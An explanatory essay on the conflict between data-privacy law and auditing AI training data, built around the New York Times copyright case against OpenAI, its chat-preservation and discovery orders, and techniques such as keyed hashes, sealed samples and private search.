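Privacy law and auditing have conflicting requirements for developers. The GDPR requires controllers to collect no more personal data than they need, to keep it no longer than they need, and in some circumstances to erase it when a person asks. Developers also separate chats from account names to protect users. An auditor would prefer every record to be kept until well after the model's release, in a form that anyone with permission could search by person. A developer that deletes its training data protects the people in it from leaks, but also destroys the best evidence of what it used. The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, filed in December 2023,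 shows how hard it is to meet both sets of requirements.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The Times and the news organisations that later joined it say that OpenAI trained its models on millions of their articles and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats them. They wanted to see users' chats to find out how often this happens, but OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it.

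In January 2025 the news organisations asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep all its chat logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set the deleted chats apart or anonymise them. By May OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would do either voluntarily. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the chat data it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion.

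The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most access through other companies' software, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). If the nurse deleted her chat about Daniel that June, it disappeared from her account, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate store that a small legal and security team could open. A hospital group with an Enterprise contract was exempt.

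The news organisations feared that the chats people delete differ from those they keep. District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If they do, the surviving chats understate the copying. This is a real statistical problem, but keeping everyone's deleted chats for months is a crude solution. Searching a random sample of deleted chats and then erasing them could have measured the difference. The court also ordered a sampling exercise, for which OpenAI searched chats it was holding for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. The result is redacted in the public version of the court papers.

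The two sides then reached an agreement that let OpenAI resume deletions from 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the company still had to keep data it had saved before that date, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The exception, which probably reflects stricter privacy laws in those places, did not cover chats that Americans had deleted that summer.

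### Twenty million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to search chats that users hadn't deleted. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, later asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI began unpacking them from storage and removing personal details. In October 2025 the parties disagreed about whether OpenAI would hand over the whole sample or only the chats that concerned news articles.

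OpenAI (2025) argued in its objection that almost all the chats were irrelevant. The news organisations had themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would match their requests, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to search for the matches and deliver only those. It also argued that removing names doesn't make people anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI added that the Times had claimed a reporters' privilege over its own logs from a tool called ChatExplorer.

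The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the news organisations call themselves in court, had already told Wang that the privacy concern was "simply a pretext", because OpenAI would have removed the personal details and a protective order would let only a small group of people bound to confidentiality see the chats. They denied conceding that 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant, and cited OpenAI research suggesting that 14 to 24% of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes. They also feared that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy.

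Twenty million sounds excessive for a few hundred relevant chats, but rare events need large samples. OpenAI had itself relied on a method from another case that used Cochran's formula for sample size:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Here *p* is the expected share of relevant chats, *e* is the acceptable error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If *p* is 0.003% and the estimate has to be within a tenth of the true share, the sample needs about 12.8 million chats. If it only has to be within half, about 512,000 are enough. With either sample, a trusted search could count the matches and show the lawyers only those, so they wouldn't need to be able to read every chat. The dispute was therefore largely about whether the lawyers could trust OpenAI to run the search.

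In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. She found that the company hadn't explained why de-identification and the protective order were inadequate safeguards. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists a third safeguard Wang considered, the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million. She also thought that chats without news articles could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

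OpenAI had compared the order to one in an insider trading case. An appeals court overturned that earlier order because it required disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without limiting them to relevant ones. Stein considered the privacy interest in ChatGPT logs weaker, because users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

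His reasoning applies better to users than to the people they write about. The nurse chose to tell ChatGPT about Daniel, who disclosed nothing himself. Even the nurse may have expected contractors, but not a newspaper's lawyers, to read her chat.

ChatGPT's users weren't parties to the case, so OpenAI spoke for them while also defending itself. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* called the protective order and the de-identification "nonsense" as protections, because researchers can often reconnect supposedly anonymous data to individuals. In *Parents sue OpenAI after son's suicide, alleging ChatGPT encouraged him*, a Times spokesperson told Fox News that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk". That claim is too strong, because if only one chat in a thousand still identified someone, the sample would contain 20,000 such chats. But the lawyers could face penalties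 for misusing the chats, whereas AOL had put its data on the open web, where anyone could try to identify the users.

### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while Stein was still considering its objection. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per chat. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less heavily redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. News Plaintiffs (2026) complain that this version still hides some of their own names and web domains, which they need to search it.

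OpenAI said in a statement that the news organisations' lawyers could search the chats but not copy or print anything irrelevant to the case, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. These terms reduce the harm from a name that wasn't removed, because a stray medical detail should never leave the system, though a lawyer could still read it.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it began using a filter to block the repetition of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her telling the parties to agree on how to remove personal details. She also found that the witness OpenAI chose to explain its data hadn't prepared properly.

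On 9 July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, and that it replaced more than 1.7 million chats in the sample, over a million of them because it had deleted the originals. The rest were replaced because of a processing error. They say the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up news on the web. In August OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026)). As of 2 November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide the main questions without a trial (Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026)).

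### A locked room for the training data

The same case led to one of the few inspections of a commercial developer's training data by its opponents in court. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the news organisations' lawyers and experts could run their own searches on OpenAI's laptops. Wang agreed to the proposal.

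The room kept the data under OpenAI's control, so only a few visitors would see the articles, résumés and phone numbers in it. But the visitors reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. On 20 November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. This could as easily have been an accident as sabotage, but either way the visitors lost their work because the company they were inspecting ran the computers. The parties then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

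The news organisations now allege that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their articles, in an internal project called Giraffe. In 2025, OpenAI told them that the Giraffe tool they had identified didn't do what they were asking for. If the allegation is right, OpenAI could have answered many of their questions without letting anyone in to inspect the data.

A neutral expert could avoid some of these problems by running the machines, recording every search and giving each side only the results it is entitled to see. The expert wouldn't need to tell OpenAI what the other side's lawyers were looking for. Even then, the method would suit a newspaper with millions of articles much better than a nurse with one résumé, who couldn't afford to send experts to San Francisco for weeks.

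### Conflicts in everyday compliance

A developer can face the same conflict without a lawsuit. OpenAI promised the Dutch complainant that it would filter their details out of future training data. To do this it has to keep the details, because its software couldn't recognise the email address on a newly crawled page if the company had deleted it from all its systems. With enough such requests, the company would have a list of people who had asked it to remove their details, including some hiding from a violent former partner.

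Scrubbing hides people's details, but it also hides evidence of what the data contained, as the 19 billion redactions did. After a filter replaces the nurse's phone number with a marker, nobody can tell from the cleaned page whose number it was, or whether it was a phone number at all. If the developer has deleted the original page, it can't answer her access request or measure how many details the filter masked by mistake. If it keeps the original, as OpenAI does, a thief or a court order could still expose her number.

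An index of everyone in the training data, which access requests seem to call for, would let a developer answer the nurse in seconds. It would also let a stalker who got into it, or a government that demanded a copy, look her up just as quickly. If the index gathered her résumé, forum posts and old addresses under one name, they could learn more about her from it than from any of the original pages.

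But, as the Dutch case showed, a developer can search for someone's details without an index. It could collect requests for a month, answer them all from one search and then delete the results. People could still misuse the search tool to do harm, so the developer would have to limit who can use it and record every use.

### Checking less, or showing less

Several methods reduce the conflict, but each of them requires trust in someone and leaves something exposed:

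| Method | Whom people must trust | What it can still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed list of opt-outs | The developer, to apply the list and protect its key | Who opted out, if the key leaks |
| Fingerprints instead of text | The developer, to record them honestly | Whether a known detail was in the data, to anyone with the key |
| Sealed sample | Whoever draws the sample and whoever holds the key | The full text of the sampled records, once someone opens it |
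| Regulator's inspection | The regulator's staff | Whatever they read |
| Independent auditor | The auditor, whom the developer may be paying | Whatever the auditor reads or publishes |
| Private search | The developer, to include all its data | A yes or no about any detail that someone enters |
| Open dataset with search and takedown | The developer, that it trained on this dataset and no other | Everything, including to people who keep copies after a takedown |

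A developer could store hashes of opted-out phone numbers instead of the numbers themselves. A plain hash gives little protection, because a computer that hashes a billion numbers per second could try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in ten seconds and recover the list. The developer should mix a secret key into each number before hashing it. When its software finds a phone number on a web page, it hashes the number with the same key and removes it if the result is on the list. This works for phone numbers and email addresses that a detector can find, but not for names, because removing every "Maria Lopez" would also remove mentions of women with that name who never opted out.

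Keyed hashes can also preserve some evidence of scrubbing. Each time the filter masks a detail, it records a keyed hash of it and the page's address. If the nurse later gives the developer her phone number, the developer can tell her that it masked the number on two pages, without having kept the number in readable form. The record would still be personal data in Europe. A separate organisation could hold the key, so that neither it nor the developer could search the record alone.

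**Sealed samples.** To check whether a company generally follows its own rules, an auditor may need surprisingly few records. If a share *f* of the training chats came from people who had opted out, a random sample of *n* chats would contain at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If one chat in 10,000 was improperly included in the training data, a random sample of 30,000 chats has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The developer could encrypt this sample when it trains the model, give the key to someone else and delete the remaining chats on schedule. The sample would have to include each account's training setting, and somebody other than the developer should choose the records. It would be almost useless for finding out what happened to one person's chat, because a sample of one chat in a thousand would have a 99.9% chance of missing the nurse's chat.

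**Private search.** She could also look for her phone number without revealing it to the developer. Here is how one protocol works, using small numbers. Each result is the remainder after division by 23.

1. Her software converts her phone number to 4. It picks a secret number, 3, calculates 4³ and sends the remainder, 18.
2. The developer raises 18 to the power of its own secret, 5, and returns the remainder, 3.
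3. Her software removes the effect of her secret by raising 3 to the power 4. The remainder is 12.
4. The developer has published a list of the phone numbers in its data, each converted in the same way and raised to the power 5. Since 4⁵ also leaves 12, her number is in the data if 12 is on the list.

In general, if *H*(*x*) is the converted phone number, *a* is her secret and *b* is the developer's,

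$$\left(\left(H(x)^{a}\right)^{b}\right)^{1/a} = H(x)^{b}$$

With the enormous numbers that real systems use, the developer can't work out her phone number from what she sends, and she can't read the other phone numbers on its list. But she could enter Daniel's number as easily as her own, and someone with unlimited searches could test every phone number in the country. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit searches or verify that people own the numbers they enter. Verification would reveal to the developer who was searching, though the search itself could stay private. A commitment to the dataset could help show that the developer hadn't left numbers off the list.

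Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand access to personal data and to the equipment that processes it. They can use this power to respond to claims of secrecy, but it helps only if they exercise it and have staff who can search such data. A qualified independent auditor could do the technical work under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor's contract should name the datasets to be inspected, because a company can give outsiders generous access to test a model for dangerous abilities without showing them its training files.

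**Open data.** Anyone can search an open dataset, so checking it requires no inspector, but thieves can also search it for passport numbers. If the curators later remove a passport number, people who have already downloaded the dataset still have it. Publishing users' chats would be much worse than the abuses an audit might find.

A sealed sample and an independent auditor would therefore be a good way to check whether a company honours opt-outs. Periodic or private searches for the nurse's own résumé would reveal much less about other people than opening the data would.

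### When privacy is a real objection

Developers' privacy objections are often correct. The nurse gains nothing if a lawyer looking for her résumé reads a stranger's divorce papers. Nobody can undo a disclosure like this, and the stranger may never learn that it happened. People are also less likely to ask a chatbot about an illness or their immigration status if they think a court could give the conversation to a newspaper.

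The objection also protects the developer, because without access to the data, nobody can show that the company ignored opt-outs or trained on pirated books. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that companies that "really cared about privacy" wouldn't collect all this data (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). This is a fair criticism of how long companies keep chats, but it doesn't answer the objection, because users whose chats have already been collected still deserve protection.

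A developer worried about exposing other people should prefer a confidential inspection to handing over copies. A qualified outsider would search all the relevant data and take away only the findings. If the developer refuses this too, privacy is probably not its only reason, especially if it already lets contractors read users' chats. An offer of inspection shouldn't count for much if the searches keep failing.

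OpenAI's record on this test is mixed. It let its opponents inspect training data and offered to search for the relevant chats itself, but it opposed giving them the whole sample, even under a protective order. In its defence, the inspectors worked for a newspaper that was suing it, and a neutral expert would have been easier to accept. Its objection to producing 78 million older chats is harder to defend, because after months of resisting, partly on privacy grounds, it told the news organisations in May 2026 that those chats had been on the inspection machine since April 2025.

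Anthropic resisted less when music publishers sued it over song lyrics. According to OpenAI, Anthropic volunteered an entire sample of five million records of users' prompts and Claude's answers. OpenAI points out that these were single exchanges, while its own sample contained entire conversations, which reveal more about the people in them. That difference is a reason to show inspectors shorter extracts rather than deny them access.
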